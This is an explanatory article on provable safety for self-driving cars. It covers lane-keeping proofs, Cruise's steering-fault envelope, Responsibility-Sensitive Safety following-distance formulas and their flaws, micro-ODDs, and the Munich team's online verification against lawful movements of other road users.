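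- the car starts in a set of safe states that is smaller than the lane limits alone would suggest.

The front wheels may turn by at most 3.5 degrees. Xu and colleagues found the set of safe states with a computer search over polynomials in four variables: the car's offset, sideways speed, heading and rate of turn. The search looks for a region that the car can always stay inside using a permitted steering angle, then alternates between improving the steering and enlarging the region.

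The car's response to steering depends on its speed, so lane keeping and cruise control affect each other. Xu and colleagues connect the two with what they call a contract. The lane-keeping part guarantees the sideways limits as long as the speed stays in its range, and the cruise-control part guarantees the speed range as long as the car stays within the sideways limits. A manufacturer could buy the parts from different suppliers as long as both parts meet the contract. In CarSim, a commercial simulator whose vehicle model is much more detailed than the one in the proof, the car stayed within all its limits when the road's curvature changed abruptly.

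Whether 0.9 metres keeps the car in its lane depends on the widths of the car and the lane. A 1.8-metre car in a 3.6-metre lane can be exactly 0.9 metres off centre before it crosses the line. The 2-metre car in the earlier example could be 15 cm over the line without violating the guarantee. Xu and colleagues leave sensor errors to future work, so their controller acts on the true offset rather than a measured one.

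Such guarantees are weaker when the car relies on a camera. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) criticises proofs that rest on rigid assumptions, such as a fixed bound on the error, because real conditions may not satisfy them. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes the camera in the analysis. Its method uses a neural network to model what the camera would see from a given state, calculates which states the car could then reach, and adds statistical bounds. The resulting guarantee is partly probabilistic. The method was tested on lane following in the CARLA driving simulator and on miniature cars.

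### If the steering itself fails

The buffer formula assumes that the steering correction works. *Contextually-aware dynamic safety envelope for autonomous vehicles*, a patent first filed in 2020 by GM Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, deals with the case where it doesn't. The system calculates the area the car could reach before stopping if a fault turned the steering hard to one side. Cruise calls this area the safety envelope, although the limit the car has to respect is the edge of the lane.

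In one version, the system repeats the calculation every 100 milliseconds. The planner first works out the speed, steering angle and rate of steering change needed to follow the route. The software then simulates two failures, one with full torque on the steering column to the left and one with full torque to the right. In both simulations, the car detects the failure and applies full brakes, after a delay for the electronics and another for brake pressure to build up. The vehicle model can account for a slippery surface or for tyre behaviour at high speed. The software compares only the furthest point the car reaches on each side with the lane's edges on a stored map. If either point is over the edge or too close to it, the software lowers the speed and the permitted rate of steering change, and tries again until both points are far enough inside the lane.

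A simplified calculation shows how speed affects whether the car stays in its lane after a fault. If the fault turns the car from a straight course onto an arc of radius R, the car moves sideways by about s²/2R over a distance s. Suppose the example car starts in the centre of its lane and brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds. From 72 km/h it travels 31 metres before it stops, so it stays in the lane only if the arc's radius is at least about 640 metres. From 36 km/h it travels 9 metres, and the radius can be as small as 57 metres.

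Cruise contrasts its design with driver-assistance systems that limit the steering rate with a fixed table of speeds. On a bend sharper than the table's designers expected, such a system may keep the car from steering fast enough to follow the road, causing the lane departure it was meant to prevent. The Cruise system can slow down for the bend and allow faster steering, or speed up on a straight road and allow only slower steering.

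The patent gives no test results. The method depends on an accurate map and on locating the car correctly on it. A steering limit that keeps a faulty car in its lane also restricts a working car that needs to leave the lane quickly. Cruise does allow other permitted regions besides the current lane, such as the central strip of that lane or all the lanes going in the same direction, with or without the bicycle lane.

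### What exceptions do to the rule

On the two-way street with the delivery van, even the widest of these regions doesn't help, because the next lane carries oncoming traffic. The van covers half of a 3.5-metre lane, which leaves 1.75 metres for a 2-metre car. If the car keeps 1 metre from the van, it has to go 1.25 metres over the centre line. The rule therefore needs an exception for a blocked lane, on condition that the oncoming lane stays clear until the car is back. To apply this exception, a monitor must distinguish a parked van from the last car in a queue at a red light and predict the oncoming traffic, whereas the original rule required information only about the car and the two lines.

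A monitor also has to allow ordinary lane changes and turns. Foretellix's *Lane Departure*, another checker for simulated drives, uses the vehicle's signalling, position and orientation to distinguish intended manoeuvres from drift. If a monitor on the road relied on the indicator, a software fault that switched on the indicator would also disable the protection.

Where snow covers the lane lines or traffic has worn them away, the software can take the edges from a map. Autoware Foundation's *Boundary Departure Checker* does this for edges that the car must never cross, such as road borders. It rates a predicted departure as "approaching" only if the car has enough room and time to brake before it. When the software uses a map, the error e must also include any error in the car's position on the map. The map may be out of date if roadworks have moved a lane. The rule must specify whether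 the monitor uses the camera or the map when they differ.

A worse problem is that the lane rule can prevent the car from passing a cyclist safely. Suppose the near side of the lane is at the kerb and a cyclist takes up the first metre. The example car, driving straight with 10 cm between it and the centre line, passes dangerously close to the cyclist, with 40 cm to spare, and still obeys the rule. To leave 1.5 metres, it would have to cross the centre line by 1 metre, which the rule forbids. A 30 cm tolerance outside the line would increase the clearance to only 80 cm, and it would apply even with a lorry coming the other way. The rule should instead allow the car to cross the line when the other lane is clear, and a new rule should forbid passing too close.

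In an emergency, the car may have to leave the lane abruptly. Suppose a pallet falls onto the road 27 metres ahead of the example car at 72 km/h. The car needs 31 metres to stop, so if it only brakes, it hits the pallet at about 29 km/h. Suppose it can instead avoid the pallet by moving 2 metres sideways, accelerating at 5 m/s². It then travels 24 metres forward before it is clear, including the same 0.3-second delay. By then it is moving sideways at about 4.5 m/s, far faster than the buffer allows, and it needs another 2 metres of sideways room to straighten out. Swerving is better than braking if the next lane is empty, but probably much worse if a bus is coming. Some rulebooks deal with this by ranking collision avoidance above lane keeping.

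With these exceptions, the rule is roughly that the car must stay at least b inside the lane lines, or inside the lane edges on the map if no lines are visible and nobody has moved the lane. If the space outside the lane is clear and will stay clear for long enough, the car may break this limit to make an intended lane change or turn, to get around something that is blocking the lane and won't move away, to give a cyclist more room than the lane has, or to avoid a worse collision when leaving the lane is the only way to do so.

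Each exception removes some false alarms but gives the monitor something else to recognise or predict, and a mistake can let the car out of its lane. If the software sees a pallet that isn't there, the long rule may let the car swerve, whereas the short rule keeps it in its lane. The long rule also undermines the argument for a separate checker, which was that the checker could be much simpler than the software it checks.

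Engineers can avoid some of this by restricting the operational design domain. A short rule causes fewer problems on a motorway with good markings and no cyclists. UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to stay in their lane. A car following this rule may have to stop behind an obstacle that a human driver would go round.

### The car in front

Lane rules don't prevent rear-end collisions, because a car can hit the one ahead while staying in the centre of its lane. Xu and colleagues therefore add a separate constraint that sets the following distance at 1.8 seconds' travel plus 10 cm, or about 40 metres at 22 m/s. Mitra also proves separately that the car keeps a minimum gap.

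Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, consider a car that drives itself within a lane at up to 100 km/h. One controller does the ordinary driving. A simpler safety controller checks the first controller's acceleration requests and can brake harder. In their basic example, the car must stop at or before a critical position, and the forbidden states are those in which it is still moving beyond that position. The safety controller must also avoid every state from which the car could no longer stop in time.

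The critical position is fixed at a red light, but it moves when the car is following another. The distance the car needs to keep then depends on how hard the driver in front might brake.

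## Keeping a safe distance: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car following another at 90 km/h would need a gap of nearly 100 metres to stop in time, braking moderately, if the one in front stopped instantly. Other drivers would keep moving into a gap that size. To follow more closely, the car's software has to assume a limit on how hard the driver in front will brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such assumptions for following, lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. All three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, and they named their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its safe distances form an envelope, and its "proper response" is the fallback when another road user comes too close.

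### Never the cause of a collision

RSS is meant to ensure that an autonomous car never causes a collision. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that a rule against ever being in that position would mean staying in the parking lot.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take their standard from the duty of care in tort law, the law on compensation for harm. This duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case after accidents, but a car needs a definition in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted one that matches human judgement, can be verified mathematically and still lets the car make progress in traffic. A rule against ever making another driver slow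 down would not meet the last requirement, because the car could seldom change lanes in heavy traffic.

The model starts from five rules that any driving instructor would recognise:

- don't hit the car in front;
- don't cut in recklessly;
- don't insist on your right of way if others fail to give it;
- take care where you can't see;
- avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

This is a short forbidden-behaviour list, but a monitor can't enforce rules that use words like "recklessly". The rest of the model restates the rules in terms of distances and accelerations.

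### The gap to the car in front

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the gap is safe if the rear car would avoid a collision in the following worst case. The front car brakes as hard as the model expects. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at the lowest rate the model allows. The smallest safe gap is

d_min = [v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)]₊

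where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during that time;
- b_min is the lowest rate at which the rear car will then brake;
- b_max is the highest rate at which the front car is expected to brake;
- [x]₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the front car also moves forward while it brakes.

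Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². If b_min is 4 m/s², the rear car covers 12.75 metres before it starts braking and 84.5 metres while braking. The front car needs 39.1 metres to stop, so the safe gap is 58.2 metres. If b_min is 8 m/s² instead, the rear car's braking distance halves and the safe gap falls to 15.9 metres.

Both figures could apply to the same car. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) defines b_min as the hardest comfortable braking and gives 4 m/s² as an example. A car that keeps the 58.2-metre gap can usually brake harder than the formula requires, so the extra 42 metres are a safety margin, whereas at 15.9 metres its full emergency braking has to work every time.

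The table shows how the first result changes when one parameter changes.

| Change | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 78.1 m |
| b_max of 10 m/s² | 66.0 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 97.3 m |
| b_min of 6 m/s² | 30.0 m |
| b_min of 8 m/s² | 15.9 m |

The two-second rule taught to learner drivers gives a gap of 50 metres at this speed. RSS can therefore require a longer gap than the rule does, or a much shorter one, depending on parameter values that the formula doesn't set.

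The required gap also affects how much traffic a road can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly that gap at 25 m/s, a lane carries about 1,420 cars an hour with gaps of 58.2 metres and about 4,300 with gaps of 15.9 metres. The two-second rule would allow about 1,640. Real traffic is less regular, and drivers who cut into the longer gaps force the cars behind to drop back again.

The response time matters more if some of the computing happens outside the car, because any network delay before the car responds would add to ρ. In the first example, each extra tenth of a second adds about 4 metres to the gap. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses the model to assess this kind of system.

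Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the parameters, because the parameters determine what each driver may assume about the others. A higher b_max covers more of the braking that occurs in practice but makes the car drive more cautiously. IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, identifies the assumptions about other road users that a safety model should consider, such as their braking and response times, but does not fix their values. A manufacturer can therefore follow the standard and still choose either of the gaps above.

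### The proof and its missing case

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is shorter than d_min. For the next ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

To prove that this response prevents a collision, it is enough to consider the worst case, in which the front car brakes at b_max. If the rear car brakes more gently than that, then once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car will be the slower one until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning, when it is safe, or when both cars have stopped, when the formula ensures that it is not negative.

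The proof extends from one episode of braking to a drive of any length by induction. A car sets off with a safe gap, and no collision can happen before the gap becomes unsafe. When it does, the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. In both cases the car drives on only from a safe gap, so the same argument applies to the next episode.

The conclusion holds only if the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or roll backwards, the rear car responds and brakes as assumed, and the rear car's sensors measure the speeds and distance correctly. A commenter on the forum post *proveably safe self driving cars* suggested calling this kind of result "provable safety modulo assumptions".

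Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the rule with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems that combine software with physical motion. Their proof rests on the invariant

x_r + v_r²/(2·b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2·b_max),

where x_r and x_f are the positions of the two cars. In words, if both cars braked now, the rear one would stop no further along the road than the front one. The response time doesn't appear because the software checks the longer distance d_min before it lets the car drive freely.

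The proof covers every controller that obeys the rule, whether it drives cautiously or aggressively. So if a separate checker enforces the rule, engineers can update the driving software without redoing the proof. Strauss and Mitsch also derived specific controllers from the general model and translated them into Python, using steps that preserve the proof. They could then run the controllers in a simulator, with a physics check like the one Bohrer and colleagues used.

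Both proofs assume that b_min is lower than b_max. Hasuo calls this assumption crucial, but it is easy to miss in the original paper because it appears in the middle of the proof, not in the statement of the result. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that, without this assumption, a rear car with better brakes may hit the front car even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's.

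Suppose a car with a b_min of 8 m/s² follows a heavily loaded lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s². If both are travelling at 25 m/s and the other values are as before, the formula gives a safe gap of zero, but the car needs 1.9 metres because it gets closer to the lorry before its better brakes take effect. If the car is approaching at 35 m/s instead, the formula gives 20.6 metres, but the car needs 26.9.

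Koopman and colleagues correct this by calculating a second distance and using the larger of the two. The second distance, in compact form, is

(v_r − v_f)·ρ + (a + b_max)·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ − v_f + b_max·ρ)²/(2·(b_min − b_max)).

The first two terms give how much the gap shrinks during the response time, and the third gives how much more it shrinks before the speeds are equal. The correction applies only if the rear car brakes harder than the front car and is still faster after the response time. A system that always assumes the vehicle in front has strong brakes will rarely need the correction, but one that shortens its gap behind a lorry will.

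### Cars alongside, oncoming traffic and junctions

RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. Let u₁ and u₂ be the speeds at which two cars are moving sideways towards each other. The distance is

d_lat = c + [s(u₁) + s(u₂)]₊, with s(u) = u·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (u + a·ρ)²/(2·b).

Here a and b are the sideways acceleration and braking rates, and c is a small allowance for cars not keeping perfectly straight. Two cars, each 2 metres wide, in the centres of neighbouring 3.5-metre lanes are 1.5 metres apart. If ρ is 0.5 seconds, a and b are 1 m/s² and c is 10 cm, they need a gap of 0.6 metres when both are driving straight. If one starts drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 1.2 metres. At 1 m/s they need 2.1 metres, which is more than the gap between them.

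Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so under RSS a situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if one drifts toward the other, it has to stop drifting and neither has to brake. A car coming up behind another in the same lane is already too close sideways, so it has to brake.

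A cut-in is reckless if the sideways move makes the situation dangerous. The driver cutting in must stop moving across. If he doesn't, the fifth rule requires the other car to brake or steer away, provided this doesn't break its obligations to anyone else. To plan the manoeuvre, the car assumes that the driver cutting in will keep accelerating or braking at the current rate. It must also get back to a safe distance. RSS therefore tells the car what to do once it is outside the envelope, a rule that Koopman found lacking in simple envelopes.

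When two cars are heading towards each other, both need room to respond and stop, and the car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. Suppose an autonomous car is passing the delivery van in the oncoming lane at 36 km/h and meets another car at the same speed. If both cars accelerate at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then the autonomous car brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 3 m/s², the safe distance is about 46 metres. The rule prevents a collision but may leave the two cars stopped facing each other beside the van. Neither is then allowed to move forward, so one of them has to reverse.

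Junctions need a different definition of safe distance. Relative to the main road, a car approaching on a side road is moving sideways at high speed, so the ordinary rule would make traffic on the main road brake for every car that was about to stop at the stop sign. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead give one route priority and treat the situation as safe if the car on the other route can still stop before the junction. Drivers with a green light have priority, but if a car has got stuck in the junction after its light turned red, they must still brake for it if they have room.

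RSS lets a car assume a maximum speed for traffic it can't see, which depends on the road and on who has priority. If the car had to allow for any speed, it would never pull out past a building on the corner, because a hidden vehicle going fast enough would hit it. For the same reason, RSS lets the car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle won't run into the road.

RSS also allows the follower to assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. If that assumption is wrong and the driver swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car, the follower may hit the stationary car without having broken any rule. At 30 m/s, a follower that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, not counting its response time, and motorway drivers often follow more closely than that.

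In all these cases, the software considers its own car and one other road user at a time. It calculates the limit each road user places on the car's acceleration or steering, then obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions so that these limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached too fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the one in front. The software would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which would take much more computing and a different proof.

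NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for autonomous cars, announced a rival model called Safety Force Field in 2019. It gives every road user a safety procedure, such as braking to a stop, and calculates the space the road user would occupy at each moment during that procedure. Cars have to act before any of these spaces overlap at the same moment. Mobileye publicly accused NVIDIA of copying RSS. NVIDIA argued for its own model by saying that it considers braking and steering together, whereas RSS calculates lengthwise and sideways distances separately. The models are similar in that both rely on every road user still having a fallback response available. They are even more alike in places without lanes, such as parking lots, where RSS also compares the paths that two braking vehicles could take.

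### Hills, ice and worn brakes

The formula treats b_min and b_max as known numbers. Koopman and two colleagues examined what determines them on real roads. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the work and employed one of the three, but the findings were not favourable to the model.

Braking depends on friction between the tyres and the road. The maximum friction force is μ, the coefficient of friction, times the force pressing the car onto the road. On a slope, that force is smaller, and gravity also pulls the car downhill. For a slope at angle θ, the best possible braking rate downhill is therefore

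b = g·(μ·cos θ − sin θ),

where g is 9.81 m/s². If μ is 0.5, as it might be on a wet road, a car can brake at 4.9 m/s² on the flat but only at 3.9 on a 10% downhill slope. If μ is 0.1, as it might be on ice, the result on that slope is zero. The brakes only balance gravity, and a moving car will not stop before the bottom.

A car also can't brake as hard in a bend, because its tyres need some of their grip to turn. If the tyres have enough grip for 8 m/s² in total and cornering uses 5 m/s², about 6.2 m/s² is left for braking.

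The car's own braking ability is hard to assess because its brakes may be hot, wet or worn, and its tyres may be cold or have little tread. The braking ability of the car in front is even harder to assess. Most cars can't brake harder than 1 g (9.81 m/s²), but better tyres or upgraded brakes can raise the limit, and leg strength may affect how hard a human driver brakes. Since the friction coefficient μ can exceed 1 for some combinations of tyre and road surface, no single b_max is certain to cover every vehicle.

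The difference in braking between the two cars matters most. The car in the earlier example keeps a 15.9-metre gap, which assumes it can brake at 8 m/s². If rain limits both cars to 5 m/s², it needs 17.9 metres, only slightly more. But if the front car still brakes at 8 m/s² while the rear car manages 5, the rear car needs 41.3 metres. If it keeps only 15.9 metres, in the worst case it hits the front car while travelling about 38 km/h faster.

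Two cars can have different grip even on the same stretch of road. Koopman and colleagues describe a snowy road on which the front car brakes on a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. An average friction value from a weather service wouldn't show the difference.

Some events break the model's assumptions. A boulder may fall onto the road and stop the front car faster than any brakes could. The road may suddenly freeze, or a lorry may spill its load. The rear car's brakes may fail during an emergency stop. Another car may cut in too close, or the car in front may swerve and reveal a much slower one.

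In the paper's most extreme example, one car follows another into a steep valley where the road is dry at first but icy from halfway down. The lead car slides through the bottom and up the other side, then slides back down. It hits the follower, which has slid to the bottom despite keeping a large gap. A one-kilometre gap might be enough for such a hill, but no one would tolerate it on a summer's day.

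### A separate distance for each kind of road

Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions for which the system is designed, into many small parts called micro-ODDs. Each micro-ODD has its own limits on friction, slope and other conditions. Engineers work out a safe distance for the worst case in each one, and the car uses the distance for the micro-ODD it is in.

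*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* gives an example for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 0.3 g. The table below shows some of its safe gaps in metres. The columns are ranges for the rear car's guaranteed braking, and the rows are ranges for the front car's maximum braking.

| Front car | Rear car 0.05–0.1 g | 0.3–0.4 g | 0.5–0.6 g | 0.6–1.0 g | 1 g or more |
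|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621.0 | 25.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5–0.6 g | 674.1 | 78.8 | 31.2 | 19.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 52.4 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| 1 g or more | 727.2 | 131.9 | 84.3 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

A car that used one following distance for all these conditions would have to stay 727 metres behind the car in front. If it could establish that its own brakes would deliver at least 0.6 g and the front car's no more than 1 g, it could follow at 40.5 metres, and the proof would still hold within each cell.

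The shortest gaps are safe only if the front car cannot brake hard. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers software that estimates the friction under the front car from data, and identifies an estimate that is too low as the critical failure. In the earlier example with a b_min of 4 m/s², an estimate that the front car can brake at only 5 m/s², when it can brake at 8, would shorten the gap from 58.2 metres to 34.8.

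The car chooses its micro-ODD by estimating how likely different conditions are. If the temperature is near freezing and it has rained recently, the car should allow for patches of ice even if its sensors haven't detected any, and should slow down before a bridge, where ice forms first. Koopman and colleagues apply the same approach to hazards other than braking. The chance that a child will run out from between parked cars is low in the middle of the night and higher when children are nearby. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should slow to a crawl. They leave the mathematics of transitions between micro-ODDs to future work.

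A developer could start with a car that drives at less than 20 km/h in most conditions, then add faster micro-ODDs as engineers test them. Splitting the domain is worthwhile only if it shortens the gap in a common situation and the car can tell which part of the domain it is in. The car might have to apply its brakes now and then to check that they still work as expected.

The patent application *Methods and Systems for Improving Permissiveness While Ensuring the Safety of an Autonomous Vehicle* (Koopman, 2021) adds a procedure for limiting the number of micro-ODDs. Engineers widen a micro-ODD and recalculate its envelope until the loss of permissiveness exceeds a threshold they have set. The application also covers transitions between envelopes, which can be gradual because a car following at 40 metres when it reaches ice can't immediately drop back to 700 metres. Special rules apply during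 the transition, but in some cases they provide only for a best effort.

Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this may look like moving the uncertainty from one place to another, but they argue that it separates what engineers can prove, that the car is safe in a given micro-ODD, from what they can only estimate, that the car has chosen the right one. The separation is useful, but it loses some of the simplicity that made RSS attractive. The formula and the table would fit in a small checker, but choosing the right cell brings back the problem of verifying perception, and if the software chooses the wrong one, the proof no longer applies.

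### Blame and safety

RSS lets a car be in a crash that a more careful driver would have avoided, as long as the crash wasn't the car's fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a case like Koopman's green light with pedestrians at the kerb. If a pedestrian steps out when a car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible, so it may approach at normal speed. Critics can object that this settles who pays for the injury but does nothing to prevent it. Hasuo presents RSS as a way to clarify the limits of manufacturers' liability, since a vehicle that follows its principles is not responsible for an accident.

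The defence of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is that nothing can protect a car in the middle lane of a motorway from every other driver, so a safety rule has to concern the car's own conduct. The fifth rule also requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing, if it can. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users followed the rules, there would be no collisions, even with hidden vehicles and pedestrians.

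That last argument gives little assurance on today's roads. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect every driver to follow the rules exactly all the time, although it accepts that RSS can help define each party's responsibility. Hasuo likewise doesn't expect RSS to eliminate accidents. The proofs therefore can't establish how many crashes RSS would prevent in mixed traffic, because that depends on how often people break its assumptions and how much room the car has left when they do.

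The fifth rule is a better reply, but it applies only once a situation is dangerous. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van, 12 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 30 km/h, the car stops after 8.5 metres. At 50 km/h, it hits the child at about 38 km/h. If the parameters are set on the assumption that nobody will run out, the car is blameless under RSS at either speed. Regulators could require a stricter assumption near schools, or Koopman's micro-ODDs could lower the speed when children are nearby. Both measures depend on someone deciding beforehand that a hidden child is reasonable to expect.

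## Checking every planned path against all lawful movements of others

RSS calculates safe distances with formulas that engineers set before the drive. A team at the Technical University of Munich instead has the car recalculate its safety envelope as it drives, based on the lanes and road users around it. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) describe a safety layer that works with any planner, including one that uses machine learning. The car may follow a planned path only after the safety layer has proved that doing so won't cause a collision. The team calls this online verification because the proof takes place during the drive. Althoff and Dolan (2014) had tried an earlier form on a vehicle at Carnegie Mellon, described in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*.

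### Which movements to allow for

The proof has to cover whatever other road users do next, which nobody knows in advance. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, a dissertation that includes the 2020 paper, Koschi (2021) compares several approaches and chooses to allow for everything that is both physically possible and lawful. That includes full acceleration, emergency braking and a rapid lane change, but not driving at 120 km/h through a town. If the car allowed for everything physically possible, it could never pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road, because the other driver might swerve. If it allowed only for what people are most likely to do, it would drive smoothly, but its path might be unsafe when somebody did something else.

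The team calls a path "legally safe" if it stays free of collisions whatever lawful movements other road users make. The traffic rules come from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, on which 78 countries base their rules for safe driving.

For each road user, the software starts from the measured position and speed, widened by the measurement error. It calculates O_dyn(t), the area the road user could occupy at time t given limits on speed and acceleration. It then keeps only the part that lies in O_legal(t), where the law allows the road user to be:

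O(t) = O_dyn(t) ∩ O_legal(t).

These areas grow quickly. Suppose a car is travelling at 36 km/h, can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², and may reach up to 60 km/h (a 50 km/h limit plus a 20% allowance for speeding). Its possible positions span 5 metres of road after one second, 19 metres after two seconds and 36 metres after three.

The software uses only a few traffic rules. Vehicles may not reverse, leave the road or move into a lane meant for the opposite direction, and they must keep a safe distance when they follow the autonomous car or merge in front of it. Pedestrians may use crossings. Someone walking towards the road may cross it roughly at right angles, and someone walking alongside it may step onto a narrow strip at its edge.

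The software starts with every physically possible movement of other road users and removes only those it has a rule against. Leaving out a traffic rule therefore makes the predicted areas too large and the car too cautious, but not less safe. The result is false alarms, whereas a forgotten entry on an ordinary forbidden-behaviour list lets a hazard go undetected. The software misses hazards when people break the rules it does include.

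### One cycle of the checker

The planner proposes an intended path, usually several seconds long, based on what other road users will most likely do. The predicted areas grow so fast that this path is seldom clear to its end, so the checker verifies only the beginning, which was the first 0.6 seconds in the team's experiments with recorded traffic. From the end of the verified part, the checker looks for a fail-safe path that avoids every predicted area and brings the car to a standstill where it is allowed to stop, which rules out places such as the middle of a junction.

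To find a fail-safe path, the software works out which parts of the road the car could reach and removes those that other road users might occupy. It picks a corridor through the remaining area, for example by staying behind a vehicle or passing it on the left, and calculates the best speed and steering within it.

If the search succeeds in time, the car drives the verified beginning of the intended path and keeps the fail-safe path in reserve. If the search fails or takes too long, the car continues along the last path that passed the check. It starts on that path's fail-safe ending only if no newer path has passed by the time the verified beginning runs out. It resumes normal driving as soon as a new path passes.

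This check means the car needs a larger gap in oncoming traffic to pass the delivery van. Suppose the car needs 5 seconds in the oncoming lane, during which it moves forward 25 metres, and another car is approaching at 36 km/h. If the other driver keeps to that speed, a gap of 75 metres is enough. But the other driver could lawfully accelerate to 60 km/h, so the checker requires 104 metres before the car passes the last point where it could still drop back behind the van.

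### Why the car stays safe from cycle to cycle

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, prove by induction that the car stays safe as long as others move lawfully. The car begins at a standstill, which is safe. Suppose it is following a verified path in some later cycle. If the checker verifies a new path, the car can switch to it, and that path has its own fail-safe ending. If not, the car keeps to the old path, which is still clear because its prediction already included every lawful movement the others could have made since.

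The proof works only if the fail-safe path ends in a state that remains safe indefinitely. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff call a state safe if a collision-free path leads from it to another safe state. They work backwards from a car standing still behind a stopped vehicle.

Finding all such states would take too long in traffic. The software uses two groups it can calculate quickly: states in which the car can still brake behind the vehicle in front, and states in which it can still swerve into the next lane and keep a safe distance there. The amount of calculation grows only in proportion to the number of road users.

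Whether braking or swerving needs less room depends on the car's speed. The team's test car had a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and limits of 4 m/s² for braking and 8 m/s² for sideways acceleration. At 50 km/h, it needs 28 metres to stop before a stationary obstacle but only 17 metres to swerve into the next lane. At 20 km/h, it needs less than 6 metres to stop and about 7 to swerve. The evasive manoeuvre that can be started latest combines braking and steering, but the software leaves it out to compute faster. Koopman recommends this kind of under-approximation.

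### What "legally safe" excludes

Like RSS, legal safety rules out only the crashes that the autonomous car would cause. Pek and Althoff write that if a collision happens, "we can verifiably argue that another traffic participant has violated traffic rules". The Munich team criticises RSS because other road users may not follow its common-sense rules. The same objection applies to the team's own method when another road user breaks the law.

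The software monitors every road user for violations. If a driver makes an illegal lane change, for example, it includes that movement in the driver's predicted area and looks for a new fail-safe path. There may not be one, because the earlier guarantee relied on the driver staying in lane. Operators can also relax rules in advance, for instance by assuming that any pedestrian near a school may cross. Koschi adds imaginary road users wherever one hidden from the sensors could matter.

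Like the proofs for RSS, the guarantee depends on perception. The sensors must detect every relevant road user, and their true positions and speeds must fall within the error limits.

### Tests on recorded traffic and with a test car

For the 2020 paper, the team recorded city traffic with a BMW 7 Series and ran the checker on the recordings. Each computation took 177 milliseconds on average, and a new cycle began every 600 milliseconds. Because the traffic was recorded, the other road users could not react to the simulated car.

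In one scene, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For about three seconds, while a cyclist was still in the way, the checker couldn't rule out a collision with an oncoming vehicle, so the car stopped at the junction. Once the cyclist had passed, the checker verified a new path, and the car turned ahead of the oncoming traffic.

In another, a man looking at his phone walked along the pavement and then crossed in front of the car. The first fail-safe path kept the car behind him. The next three intended paths failed the check, so the car followed the fail-safe path and slowed down until he had crossed. This worked because the team had relaxed the rules for this pedestrian beforehand. Under the ordinary rule for someone walking alongside the road, his predicted area would have included only the strip at the road's edge. Without the team's help, a car would have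 to detect that he wasn't paying attention, which is much harder than calculating where he could walk.

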